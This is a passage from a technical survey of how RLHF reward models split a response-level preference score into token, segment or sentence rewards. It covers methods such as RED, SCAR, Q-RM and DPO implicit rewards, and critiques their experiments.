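Here $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Without clipping, the average advantage would stay at $A$. Suppose four tokens have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the clipping limits are 0.5 and 1.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The factors are then 1.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75, which average 0.875, so clipping reduces the average advantage by an eighth. More importantly, the shares change how strongly training affects each token rather than moving reward to an earlier point, so the argument that redistributing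 reward without changing its total leaves the best policy unchanged does not apply.

The experiments used Gemma-2-9B, trained on a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate reward model rated *S2T-RLHF*'s answers better than those of standard RLHF in 51.1 per cent of comparisons and worse in 39.5 per cent. Against *SCAR*, the figures were 45.8 and 44.1 per cent. On AdvBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, *SCAR* beat *S2T-RLHF* by 49.6 to 44.4 per cent.

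The more informative test replaced the bargaining rule with equal shares for every sentence. The complete method had beaten standard RLHF by 53.3 to 38.3 per cent, and with equal shares it still won by 51.4 to 38.8. Choosing which sentences deserved more credit made little difference to answer quality, but it made early training steadier, with the training objective fluctuating about a sixth as much from step to step. Replacing the token network with equal shares within each sentence had a larger effect, reducing wins to 48.5 per cent.

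A single illustrative run with a high learning rate gives some support to the paper's warning about dividing the score finely. The rewards of ABC and *SCAR* fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while *S2T-RLHF* remained stable. A training step with *S2T-RLHF* took 21.18 seconds, less than with *SCAR*, and scoring the copies with missing words took 8.81 of those seconds.

### What does a score for incomplete text mean?

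A reward model's loss depends only on the scores of complete responses, so training sets no target for the score of a partial response. Li and colleagues argue that a model which scores whole sequences naturally provides a running evaluation. This may be roughly true, because the network reads every prefix with the same parameters, but it assumes that what the model learns from complete responses generalises to partial ones.

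A reward model might penalize a prefix because it is unfinished. Suppose "The Moon is", "The Moon is 384,000" and "The Moon is 384,000 km from Earth" all score −1 for lacking an ending, and adding the full stop raises the score to 1. RED then gives the full stop a reward of 2 and the correct figure a reward of 0. The calculation is accurate, but it measures how truncation affects the model's score. Scoring prefixes only at the ends of sentences would reduce this problem, but it would not give separate scores to the words within each sentence.

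Removing words from the middle of a response creates stranger texts. The paper on *SCAR* says that $v(S)$, the value of keeping a set of segments $S$, should ideally be the average score when the language model keeps those segments and rewrites the rest. In practice, the method fills the gaps with empty spaces. Shapley values give equal weight to every possible number of remaining segments, so a comparison removes about half of the response on average. When the segments are tokens, the reward model mostly scores incoherent fragments. "The Moon is not than Earth" may score badly for its grammar, and "bigger" then gets credit for making the sentence grammatical.

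The choice of filler can matter as much as the method. Fillers are all supposed to represent the absence of a word, but different fillers lead to different credit. When Wu, Tan and colleagues replaced the padding token with the end-of-text token, average accuracy dropped from 53.8 to 50.3 per cent, slightly below the 50.6 per cent they got from step scores without dividing them over tokens. An embedding of zeros gave 51.4 per cent, and the average embedding of the whole vocabulary gave 52.5 per cent.

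*S2T-RLHF* deletes a single word at a time, which keeps the text closer to the reward model's training data but can hide the value of repeated information. If a response gives the right distance twice, removing either figure may leave the score unchanged, so both appear worthless. Removing both would show that the information mattered. Shapley values handle this case well because they include combinations in which one copy is already gone, but they require scoring damaged text, for which the reward model's scores are least reliable.

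Researchers can check prefix scores without human annotations by cutting a response off at some point, having the language model complete it many times, and comparing the prefix score with the average score of the completed versions. A close match would justify treating RED's score differences as advantages for that language model. When words have been removed from a text, researchers can fill each gap with several fluent alternatives and check whether the average score agrees with the score of the text with blanks. *SCAR* lists among its limitations the assumption that a reward model can score partial text meaningfully.

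### An accurate explanation of the wrong score

Even if every fragment could be scored without error, the credit would reflect the reward model's judgments, which can be wrong. If the reward model never learned that the Moon is smaller than Earth, it might add half a point for the false claim in segment B because the claim sounds informative. Prefix differences, Shapley values and gradients could all measure that half point correctly. A developer who used these methods to find errors would miss the false claim, and one who trained a model on the resulting credit would reinforce it.

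In one RED experiment, the objective itself was the problem. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on separate scores for helpfulness and harm, combining RED with RLOO, a simpler algorithm than PPO that has no value function. Training with token rewards raised the helpfulness score from 1.326 to 2.270, but the harm score worsened, rising from 0.852 to 2.049, and the share of safe answers fell from 44.19 to 36.99 per cent.

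Li and colleagues give another example, about the first king of Belgium. The model trained with ordinary PPO denied that the country had a king. The model trained with RED correctly named Leopold I, which they present as an improvement. But it also gave the wrong month for his death and wrongly said he led the Allied forces in the Hundred Days campaign against Napoleon. Denser rewards don't discourage invented details unless the reward model penalizes them.

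*S2T-RLHF* acknowledges that redistributing a score cannot correct a reward model that misjudges responses. Redistribution also cannot help when the reward model scores the rater's chosen response higher for a different reason than hers, such as its greeting, when she chose it because she believed the wrong figure in it. Any test of whether the reward model predicts her preferences would count this pair as a success, but the token rewards would still credit words that had no part in her choice.

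## Can a reward model learn token or segment rewards from preference labels alone?

Dividing a finished reward model's score means applying the model to text it wasn't trained to score. Building the division into training avoids this. The reward model outputs a separate number for each unit of a response (a token, segment or sentence), and a fixed rule combines these numbers into one score. Training fits that score to ordinary preference labels, so raters don't have to mark any text.

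Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, adapted this recipe from imitation learning, a field that includes much research on robots. If $r_\phi(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for unit $a_t$ after the text $s_t$, the response's score and the training loss are

$$e_\phi(x,y) = f\big(\{r_\phi(s_t,a_t)\}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(e_\phi(x,y_w)-e_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

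The rule $f$, called the aggregation function, is an assumption about how the rater combines her reactions to parts of a response into a verdict on the whole. One rater might add up the good and bad points, while another might decide by the best or worst part.

### One label, several ways to credit it

Suppose a reward model partway through training gives the units of the two Moon responses the rewards in the table below. The rater preferred the response with the greeting. The last three columns show how strongly her label pushes each reward up or down under three aggregation functions. (Training multiplies every push by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order.)

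| Unit | Current reward | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Preferred response* | | | | |
| "Great question!" | 0.9 | +1 | +1/2 | +1 |
| "The Moon is 348,000 km from Earth." | 0.6 | +1 | +1/2 | 0 |
| *Rejected response* | | | | |
| "The Moon is 384,000 km from Earth." | 0.6 | −1 | −1/3 | −1 |
| "That is an average," | 0.3 | −1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| "and the distance varies over the month." | 0.3 | −1 | −1/3 | 0 |

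With a sum, every unit gets the same push. With a mean, each response gets the same total push, so a unit in a long response gets less of it. With a maximum, the greeting gets all the credit because it already had the highest reward. If the wrong figure had started at 0.95, it would have got all the credit instead, so training can reinforce the model's early guess.

Training with a minimum raises the reward of the lowest-scoring unit in the preferred response, which is the sentence with the wrong figure. This makes sense if the rater judges a response by its worst part, since she must have found that part tolerable.

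Yang and colleagues discuss the sum, the mean and smooth versions of the maximum and minimum. The soft maximum is proportional to

$$\beta \log \sum_t \exp(r_t/\beta),$$

where a small $\beta$ brings it close to the true maximum. At $\beta = 0.3$, the greeting in our example would get 73 per cent of the push on the preferred response and the figure 27 per cent.

The token rewards always lie between 0 and 1, so summing them can favor a long mediocre response over a short good one. For example, twenty tokens with rewards of 0.3 add up to 6, while eight tokens with rewards of 0.7 add up to 5.6. Averaging the rewards removes this advantage. Taking the maximum may suit tasks where one key token matters more than several mediocre ones, such as writing a prompt that steers another model.

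None of these rules removes the ambiguity between rewards that give every response the same total. Two sets of token rewards with the same sum also have the same mean. The maximum leaves the rewards even less determined, because it only requires that the other units' rewards not exceed the highest one.

### Early token-level reward models

Yang and colleagues train the reward model on rankings of several texts, made by people or by an automatic metric. If there are no example answers, training raises or lowers each sampled token's probability according to that token's own reward, without adding later rewards. If there are examples, each token's reward sets its weight in the imitation loss. In both cases, the placement of credit directly affects what the language model learns. They also retrain the reward model during the first half of training, because the language model's writing changes.

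They tested the method on prompt writing and summarisation, and judged it by how well the trained models performed. In a 2025 update, they used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with either token rewards or whole-response rewards, a larger comparison than the earlier tests. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, the token version won 49.3 per cent of comparisons with a fixed opponent, and the whole-response version won 36.6 per cent. These results do not measure how accurately the token rewards identify the tokens responsible for a preference.

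*TLCR* (2024) instead uses a strong language model to rewrite each response, and an algorithm finds the smallest set of edits that turns the original into the rewrite. These edits supply a preference label for each token. A discriminator model is trained to predict the labels, and its confidence becomes the token's reward. The reward is therefore smaller in magnitude for a token whose label is predicted with low confidence than for an obvious mistake, whereas earlier methods gave both the same fixed value.

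The rewriting model adds its own judgment about each word, so this method does not learn from preference labels alone. If the model deletes "Great question!" and corrects the figure, its edits count against both the greeting and the original figure, even if the rater chose the response for its greeting. *TLCR* reports gains on open-ended generation benchmarks, but those gains cannot show whether the edited words were the ones that mattered to a rater.

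### Cutting a response into segments

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, argue that single tokens are too small to reward sensibly and whole responses too large. They cut the text where the language model is unsure how to continue. Before each token, the supervised fine-tuned model has a probability for every possible next token, and the entropy of these probabilities is

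$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

If the entropy exceeds a cutoff, usually 1.75, the next token starts a new segment. With natural logarithms, 1.75 is the entropy of a choice between about six equally likely tokens. The idea is that the start of a phrase is harder to predict than the words that follow it within the phrase.

Segmenting by entropy can fail to isolate an error, because entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction was before the token appeared, not how unlikely that token was. Suppose the model gives "384,000" a very high probability after "The Moon is", but a response says "348,000". The entropy is low, so the rule makes no cut, and the wrong figure shares a segment and its reward with the harmless words before it.

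Yin and colleagues score a response by the mean of its segment rewards. They chose the mean because preferred responses in their data seemed to have better parts on average, and they say other datasets may need a different function. They trained the reward model on about 700,000 preference pairs from several public sources.

#### Normalising and spreading the rewards

PPO maximises the sum of the segment rewards, although the reward model was trained on their mean. Adding 0.5 to every segment's reward leaves the difference between two responses' means unchanged, so the preference labels don't determine the zero point. But the same change adds 10 points to the sum for a response with 20 segments and only 5 for one with 10, which encourages longer answers.

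Yin and colleagues normalise each reward according to its place in the response. If a segment is a fraction $p$ of the way through, its reward becomes

$$\frac{r - \mathrm{Mean}(p)}{\mathrm{Std}(p)}, \quad \mathrm{Mean}(p) = w_\mu\log p + b_\mu, \quad \mathrm{Std}(p) = w_\sigma\log p + b_\sigma.$$

A regression on 60,000 sampled data points estimates the four constants. This cancels any constant added to all the rewards and accounts for response openings, which are typically greetings with little information.

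Normalising rewards by position also changes what the credit means. If opening segments average 0.4 and "Great question!" gets 0.4, its normalised reward is zero, even if raters generally like greetings. Normalising also doesn't preserve the response's total reward. If rewards vary half as much near the start as near the end, an early segment that beats its local average by one point gets twice the normalised reward of a late segment that does the same.

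Finally, the method divides each segment's reward equally among its tokens. If "348,000 km from Earth" is one segment of six tokens with a reward of −3, each token gets −0.5, even the harmless ones.

#### What the experiments compare

The table compares reward units for Phi3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). Each version used a reward model trained for its unit, and GPT-4 models judged the answers. The AlpacaEval figures correct for the judges' preference for long answers.

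| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval wins (%) | Arena-Hard wins (%) | MT-Bench score | Average characters on AlpacaEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 18.89 | 25.1 | 7.33 | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 31.3 | 7.46 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | 7.51 | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 7.65 | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 7.58 | 1,940 |

Segment rewards did best on all three benchmarks, and they also beat token and whole-response rewards with two other base models. But with Llama 3 8B, they scored only slightly higher than token rewards on AlpacaEval (25.11 against 23.84) and almost the same on MT-Bench (7.15 against 7.13). The "sentence" version split text at commas and colons as well as full stops, so many of its units were clauses.

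One variant trained the segment reward model as usual but gave PPO only the mean segment reward at the end of each response. It scored 27.15 on AlpacaEval and 30.9 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as PPO with an ordinary reward model. The segment model's overall scores were therefore no more useful than an ordinary model's, and the improvement came from giving rewards during the response.

The reverse variant applied an ordinary reward model to segments. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 14.39 per cent, below that of the untrained model, and its answers shrank to 691 characters. This shows the danger of scoring partial text with a reward model that wasn't trained to do so. The variant apparently doesn't test RED, which uses the change between neighbouring scores as the reward rather than the scores themselves.

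The choice of normalisation mattered more than the choice of unit. Without normalisation, the segment method's AlpacaEval result fell from 31.05 to 19.64 per cent. It fell to 17.34 when all segments shared one mean and standard deviation, and to 20.30 when the mean and standard deviation came from final segments. These drops are about twice the gap between segments and sentences, so a unit that did badly might do better with different normalisation.

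How the reward is spread within a segment also affected the results. Putting it all on one token, with zeros elsewhere, reduced the AlpacaEval win rate to 25.98 per cent but raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 34.0 to 39.1 per cent. Giving every token the full segment reward lowered both. Yin and colleagues attribute these effects to a few very negative rewards in long texts, which are diluted by the zeros and amplified when repeated on every token.

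The paper also compares different entropy cutoffs. A cutoff of 1.5, which makes shorter segments, gave weaker results than cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25, which produced segments averaging 10 to 22 tokens. The paper equates this with about three to seven words, but at the usual English rate of three words per four tokens, it would be closer to eight to sixteen.

Yin and colleagues give examples of localisation but do not measure it. They colour two texts by reward, one about Buddhism and the other about earthquakes. The earthquake text repeats the same sentence. The segment model gives the repetitions low rewards, while the token model gives some of them high rewards and assigns different rewards to parts of the same word. The segment model looks more sensible in these examples, but the language model wrote both texts during training, so no rater had given a preference on them.

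### Learning how much each sentence counts

A sentence-level reward model from 2025 learns part of the aggregation function instead of fixing it in advance. It reads the reward output at the start and end of each sentence and takes the difference, much as RED does for tokens. An attention mechanism then combines the differences into a response score, which training fits to preference labels in the usual way. In outline, if $R_j$ is the output at the end of sentence $j$ and $w_j$ is the sentence's weight, the score is

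$$e = \sum_j w_j\,(R_j - R_{j-1}).$$

If all the weights were equal, the intermediate outputs would cancel, and the labels would train only the difference between the last output and the first. Unequal weights keep the intermediate outputs in the score. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for two sentences, the score is $0.3R_2 + 0.4R_1 - 0.7R_0$, so the label also trains $R_1$, the output after the first sentence. The model therefore gets some training on unfinished responses, which an ordinary reward model does not.

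But each sentence now has both a score and a weight. A sentence with a score of 2 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.2, as does one with a score of 0.5 and a weight of 0.4. The first deserves four times as much credit as the second if we compare their scores, but the same amount if we compare their contributions.

The model beat a response-level reward model by 2.7 per cent on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank pairs of responses correctly. It also outperformed the other methods tested on AlpacaEval. Neither benchmark measures whether the model assigns rewards to the right tokens or segments.

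### Separating token rewards from writing

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, object to obtaining token rewards from the same model that learns to write. A language model can be confident about a wrong answer, and they show an example where a DPO-trained model puts high rewards on line breaks. Their Q-function reward model (Q-RM) uses a separate network that never writes text. It takes the text so far, $s_t$, and a token, $a_t$, and outputs a number called a logit, $Z(s_t,a_t)$. In theory, the logits for all possible tokens define a "discriminative policy":

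$$\phi(s_t,a_t) = \frac{\exp Z(s_t,a_t)}{\sum_a \exp Z(s_t,a)}.$$

#### Deriving the objective

The derivation uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives a bonus for keeping several options open. In this setting, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\phi^*(s_t,a_t) = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t).$$

$V^*$ is the best total still achievable before choosing a token, and $Q^*$ is the best total achievable after choosing $a_t$, both including later bonuses. The right-hand side is therefore a version of the optimal advantage. It differs from the token's reward only by shaping:

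$$\beta\log\phi^*(s_t,a_t) - r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

Chen, Yang and colleagues assume that preferences depend on the mean token reward. Averaging over a response cancels all the values except the one at the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that value, but it is divided by each response's length, so a small correction $\delta$ remains if the lengths differ.

The remaining difficulty is the sum over all possible tokens in $\phi$, which would require a logit for the whole vocabulary at every position. If $z_t$ is the highest logit at position $t$, we can write

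$$\log\phi(s_t,a_t) = Z(s_t,a_t) - z_t - \log\sum_a \exp\big(Z(s_t,a)-z_t\big).$$

The last term is never smaller than zero or larger than the entropy of the discriminative policy at that point. If one token is clearly best, both are close to zero. If two tokens are equally good and all others are hopeless, both are 0.69. Chen, Yang and colleagues assume that the entropy is close to zero and drop the term. They then replace $\delta$ and the highest logits with one fixed offset, $\gamma$. This gives the training objective, where $N$ and $M$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses:

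$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_t Z(s_t^w,a_t^w) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_t Z(s_t^l,a_t^l)\Big] - \gamma\right).$$

With their settings of $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 2$, the preferred response's mean logit must be 10 points higher before its predicted chance of winning reaches 50 per cent. The offset therefore acts as a fixed margin that every pair should exceed, whereas the quantity it replaces varies between pairs.

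#### How safe are the simplifications?

The near-zero-entropy assumption suits arithmetic better than conversation. There may be only one good token after "2 + 3 =", but an answer that begins "The Moon is" could continue with "about", "roughly" or "384,000". A policy that chose among those three with equal probability would have an entropy of about 1.1 nats.

Chen, Yang and colleagues support the assumption by reporting an average entropy of 0.078 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on solutions to school mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues' segments suggest a higher average for general prompts. If those segments average about ten tokens at a cutoff of 1.75, roughly one token in ten has an entropy above 1.75, so the average over all tokens must be at least about 0.175. The models differ, and neither figure comes from a trained discriminative policy, but the assumption looks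 less secure outside mathematics.

After the simplifications, Q-RM's objective is the same as the common recipe. The model outputs one unrestricted number per token, and training fits the mean of these numbers to the preference labels with a margin. Nothing in the simplified loss forces the numbers to behave like $Q^*$. The derivation gives them an interpretation under its assumptions, but predicting preference labels well wouldn't confirm that interpretation.

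#### Using the logits as advantages

If the logits do come from the optimal policy, subtracting their probability-weighted average at each position gives the optimal advantage, apart from the scale set by $\beta$. Suppose the only plausible tokens after "The Moon is" are "384,000", with a logit of 3, and "348,000", with a logit of 1. Their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, so the average logit is 2.76 and the advantages are 0.24 and −1.76. Adding 5 to both logits doesn't change the advantages, because the average also rises by 5.

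Q-RM therefore treats each logit as already including the value of what comes later. In PPO, the value function learns to predict the standardised logit of the next token. Apart from the drift penalty, the advantage is the actual logit minus this prediction. In REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm with no value function, the standardised logit multiplies the update to the token's probability.

This method depends heavily on placing credit on the right tokens, unlike methods that add up later rewards. Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Bradley–Terry training determines only differences between scores, while REINFORCE uses the logits as absolute returns. An offset shared by every candidate token at a position cancels in REINFORCE only on average over many samples. It doesn't cancel when someone reads the logits as credit, so a high logit on "348,000" may just mean that every candidate token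 scores highly at that position.

#### Results, and a ranking that changes

In the main experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model guided the training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. For mathematics, the preference pairs were correct and incorrect answers sampled from nine models, so the labels came from answer keys, not raters. Before training, the Llama model's average first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was 45.33 per cent. Q-RM raised it to 52.59 with PPO and 53.28 with REINFORCE. An ordinary reward model raised it to 46.74 and 48.58, and Yang and colleagues' method to 48.53 and 47.08.

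Q-RM also needed about a twelfth as many training samples as the ordinary reward model to reach comparable accuracy on GSM8K. On MATH, its best score was 31.60 per cent, compared with 28.20 per cent for a model trained on human labels for individual solution steps. The two models learned from different solutions, so the difference between token and step rewards may not explain the whole gap.

The reading comprehension experiments used Wu and colleagues' questions and their three reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Q-RM averaged 0.596 with PPO and 0.592 with REINFORCE, against 0.561 and 0.581 for the ordinary reward model. The reported standard errors of 0.04 to 0.07 are larger than these gaps. Relevance improved most with PPO, while factuality barely changed (0.681 against 0.680), so there is little sign that Q-RM learned to penalize wrong facts.

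The instruction-following experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences from AI models, for training and AlpacaEval 2.0 for evaluation. The table gives win rates, with length-corrected rates in brackets.

| Reward model | With PPO (%) | With REINFORCE (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, whole response | 24.46 (24.33) | 26.39 (26.53) |
| Attention weights (ABC) | 25.55 (25.07) | 24.87 (25.05) |
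| Implicit token rewards from DPO | 25.64 (25.76) | 24.28 (24.51) |
| Yang and colleagues' method, with the mean | 28.93 (26.46) | 26.38 (25.44) |
| Q-RM | 27.24 (26.05) | 29.34 (27.07) |

The paper's abstract claims that Q-RM consistently beats every baseline, but the mean of bounded token rewards beats it with PPO. The ordinary reward model ranks last with PPO and second with REINFORCE. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the plain win rates have standard errors of about 1.4 points. But if the changes in ranking are real, localisation cannot explain them, because a given reward model assigns the same credit to a given text whichever algorithm uses it. The ranking must also depend on how well the rewards suit the algorithm.

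Q-RM predicted whole-response preferences less accurately than the ordinary reward model. On RewardBench, it chose the better response in 71.41 per cent of safety pairs and 82.21 per cent of reasoning pairs, compared with 78.78 and 87.21 per cent for the ordinary model. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy on pairs is a poor indicator of how useful a reward model is for training. But lower accuracy still matters to anyone who wants to know what raters reacted to, because the token rewards come from a model that gets more of the raters' choices wrong.

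The Q-RM paper again only illustrates localisation, using coloured solutions to school mathematics problems in which correct numbers such as "0.05" get high rewards and wrong ones such as "$135" get low rewards. One can often identify the first wrong number in a solution, so the paper could have counted how often that number received the lowest reward. Even a perfect result would have shown only that Q-RM finds errors, not that it finds what influenced a person's preference.

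### What size of unit suits credit?

Many tokens mean little by themselves. Llama 3.1's vocabulary contains fragments such as "Brit", "cod" and "redd", as Yin and colleagues note, and what these contribute depends on later tokens. A left-to-right reward model scores each token using only the text up to that point, so it gives "not" in "The Moon is not" the same score whether the sentence ends in "bigger than Earth" or "smaller than Earth". A reward at the end of the phrase can reflect the complete claim.

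Larger units also leave fewer reward values undetermined. A 200-token response has 199 free values with one reward per token, 19 with 20 segments, and three with four sentences. But larger units give less detail. A single reward for the sentence "The Moon is 348,000 km away and smaller than Earth" has to cover a false claim and a true one, and if the method spreads that reward evenly, it penalizes the true claim too.

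Dividing a response into smaller units does not provide more information from the rater. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du et al., 2025) studies a setting where the learner receives separate feedback on each segment. Using more segments reduces the learner's losses exponentially when each piece of feedback is a yes-or-no judgment, but helps surprisingly little when it is the segment's total reward. A preference label provides neither kind of feedback, because the rater judges the whole response once.

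People also react to spans of different lengths. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators marked passages of roughly 80 words, while a translator may object to a single word. Segments of 15 tokens would split an 80-word passage into about seven pieces and group the translator's word with a dozen others she didn't object to.

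## What token rewards does direct preference optimisation learn?

A developer who has trained a language model with DPO doesn't need a separate network such as Q-RM to get a number for every token. It is enough to compare each token's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model:

$$\hat r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

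These implicit token rewards add up to the response's score in the DPO loss. Many other sets of numbers have the same sum, so the sum alone does not make these rewards credit. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that under ideal conditions each reward is a kind of advantage, which is a reason to take them seriously as credit.

### Deriving the implicit token reward

The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the total of the token rewards $r(s_t,a_t)$ minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty at each token is $\beta\log\pi - \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues move the reference part into the reward, as a fixed term that is higher for tokens the reference model makes more likely. The remaining part favours models that spread probability over several tokens.

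As in the derivation of Q-RM, $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the best totals still achievable before and after choosing a token, here with the reference bonus included. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right).$$

Researchers call this policy soft because it gives every token some probability, and better tokens exponentially more. The Bellman equation links one step to the next. It states that the value of choosing a token is what the token brings now plus the best total achievable afterwards:

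$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

Taking the logarithm of the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The implicit token reward of the best policy is therefore the original token reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. When we add up the rewards over a response, the intermediate values cancel and the value at the end is zero, which leaves

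$$\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_0).$$

Two responses to the same prompt share $V^*(s_0)$, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model being trained gives the DPO loss.

### An advantage with an unusual baseline

A small example shows which of the many possible sets of token rewards this procedure picks. Suppose every answer to the Moon question begins with "About", and the reference model then writes "348,000" or "384,000" with equal probability. For simplicity, let $\beta$ be 1. The table starts from two sets of token rewards that give every response the same total.

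| Token | Penalty on the figure | Penalty on "About" | Implicit token reward in both cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "About" | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| "348,000" | −2 | 0 | −1.43 |
| "384,000" | 0 | +2 | +0.57 |

Both sets lead to the same best policy, which writes the right figure 88 per cent of the time and the wrong one 12 per cent. The implicit rewards depend only on the two models' probabilities, so they are also the same for both sets, and "About" gets no blame.

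The wrong figure has an advantage of −1 relative to the reference model's average choice and −2 relative to the best choice. Its implicit reward of −1.43 lies in between because $V^*$ is a soft average over the reference model's choices that gives more weight to the better ones. A larger $\beta$ moves $V^*$ towards the plain average, and a smaller $\beta$ moves it towards the value of the best choice.

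The baseline depends on the reference model, so the credit does too. If the reference model had written the wrong figure only 10 per cent of the time, the same rater's preferences would give "348,000" a reward of −1.91 and "384,000" a reward of 0.09 instead of 0.57.

The sign of an implicit reward needs care for a related reason. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average implicit reward at any position, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, can never be above zero. (In the table it is −0.43.) Engineers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so it tends to write those responses. Their implicit rewards should then fall on average during DPO, as they did in the researchers' experiment on Reddit summaries. The rewards of the rejected responses fell further, and the loss requires only that difference. The rater may therefore have had no objection to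 a token with a negative reward in a preferred response. *TLRS-DPO*, a 2026 method that uses the same token scores, treats high scores in a rejected response as misplaced confidence, but those scores could also belong to words that both responses share.

### What the theorem leaves to the data

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO with a sufficiently flexible model can represent any token reward function, up to shaping, without changing the preferences it predicts. They acknowledge, however, that how close a trained model comes to the true advantages depends on its training data.

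In principle, we could work out each token's credit if we knew the total reward of every possible response to the prompt. Those totals would give us the best policy's probability for each response, and from these we could calculate its probability for each token. But the credit for a first token such as "About" depends on the totals of all the responses that begin with it and all those that don't, and a preference dataset typically contains only two responses to a prompt.

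Many solutions fit those two equally well. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a lead of one point for the first Moon response requires its probability to grow by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the other's. If the response has fifteen tokens and the rejected response's probability stays the same, training could roughly double the probability of each token. It could also raise the probability of three tokens in the greeting by a factor of 28 each and leave the rest unchanged, provided those three were improbable enough to begin with. The loss is 0.31 in both cases. Which solution the model finds depends on its starting point, the optimiser and the other pairs in the dataset.

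### How the reference model's confidence changes the size of a reward

The logarithm measures proportional change. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a token whose probability falls from 0.20 to 0.05 gets a reward of

$$0.1\times\ln(0.05/0.20)\approx -0.139,$$

while one that falls from 0.98 to 0.97 gets about −0.001. The first probability fell by fifteen times as much, but the penalty is about 135 times as large.

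A language model gives each candidate token a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities. When training raises a token's score by 0.5, the implicit reward depends on the token's starting probability. A token that starts at 0.20 rises to 0.29 and gets a reward of 0.038, while one that starts at 0.98 rises to 0.988 and gets a reward of 0.0008. Positions where the reference model was unsure therefore tend to produce large implicit rewards, whether or not a rater cared about them.

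Positive credit also has a ceiling, because no probability can exceed one. If the reference model already gave "384,000" a probability of 0.98, the figure's implicit reward can be at most 0.002, even if a rater chose the response entirely because it has the right distance. Negative credit has no such limit. A token that becomes ten times less likely gets −0.23, even if its probability only falls from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred thousand.

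### The salary example

Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model that they trained with DPO on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars, was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job, and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers planted two errors in a correct summary of this post, changing the offer to "250k" and the job to a "management position". They coloured every token in both versions by its implicit reward.

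The colours marked the two errors, while the other tokens had similar values in both versions. The model also identified the second error after processing the first. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a promising sign that the model can combine what it learned from different training examples. They report that the rewards also marked "busted knee" and "iPhone" as wrong in two other summaries.

This evidence comes from three posts judged by eye, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study. The comparison is unusually clear because the two versions are almost identical apart from the planted errors. But "250k" is a very surprising word after a post about 38,000 dollars, and surprising words can have large implicit rewards for the reasons above. A useful control would replace "38k" with something equally unexpected but true. If that stood out as well, the colours would reflect unusual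 wording more than error. No rater compared these pairs, so the example can help show whether DPO finds mistakes, but not whether mistakes decided the original preference labels.

Log-ratios can locate a difference when its cause is simple. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B with two prompts, one that gave the user's preferred time of day as morning and one that left it blank. It compared the token probabilities under the two prompts on texts that differed in a few words, and the largest differences fell on those words. The cause there was one explicit instruction, whereas DPO has to infer the cause from thousands of labels that don't state one.

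### Line breaks and nearly uniform rewards

Chen, Yang and colleagues give a less encouraging example in their Q-RM paper. They took two solutions to a school mathematics problem, one preferred and one rejected, and coloured each token by its implicit reward from a DPO-trained model. The line breaks in both solutions got high rewards, while decisive numbers such as "$7" and "$133" did not stand out.

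Their objection that a model can be confident and wrong is only partly fair to DPO, which rewards confidence only if training increased it. A wrong number with a probability of 0.95 under both the trained model and the reference model gets an implicit reward of zero. The arithmetic better supports their other objection, that dividing by the reference model's probability can produce outliers. A solution can often either continue a line or start a new one. If the reference model is unsure which will come next, the probability of a line break has room to rise, so the break can get a large reward.

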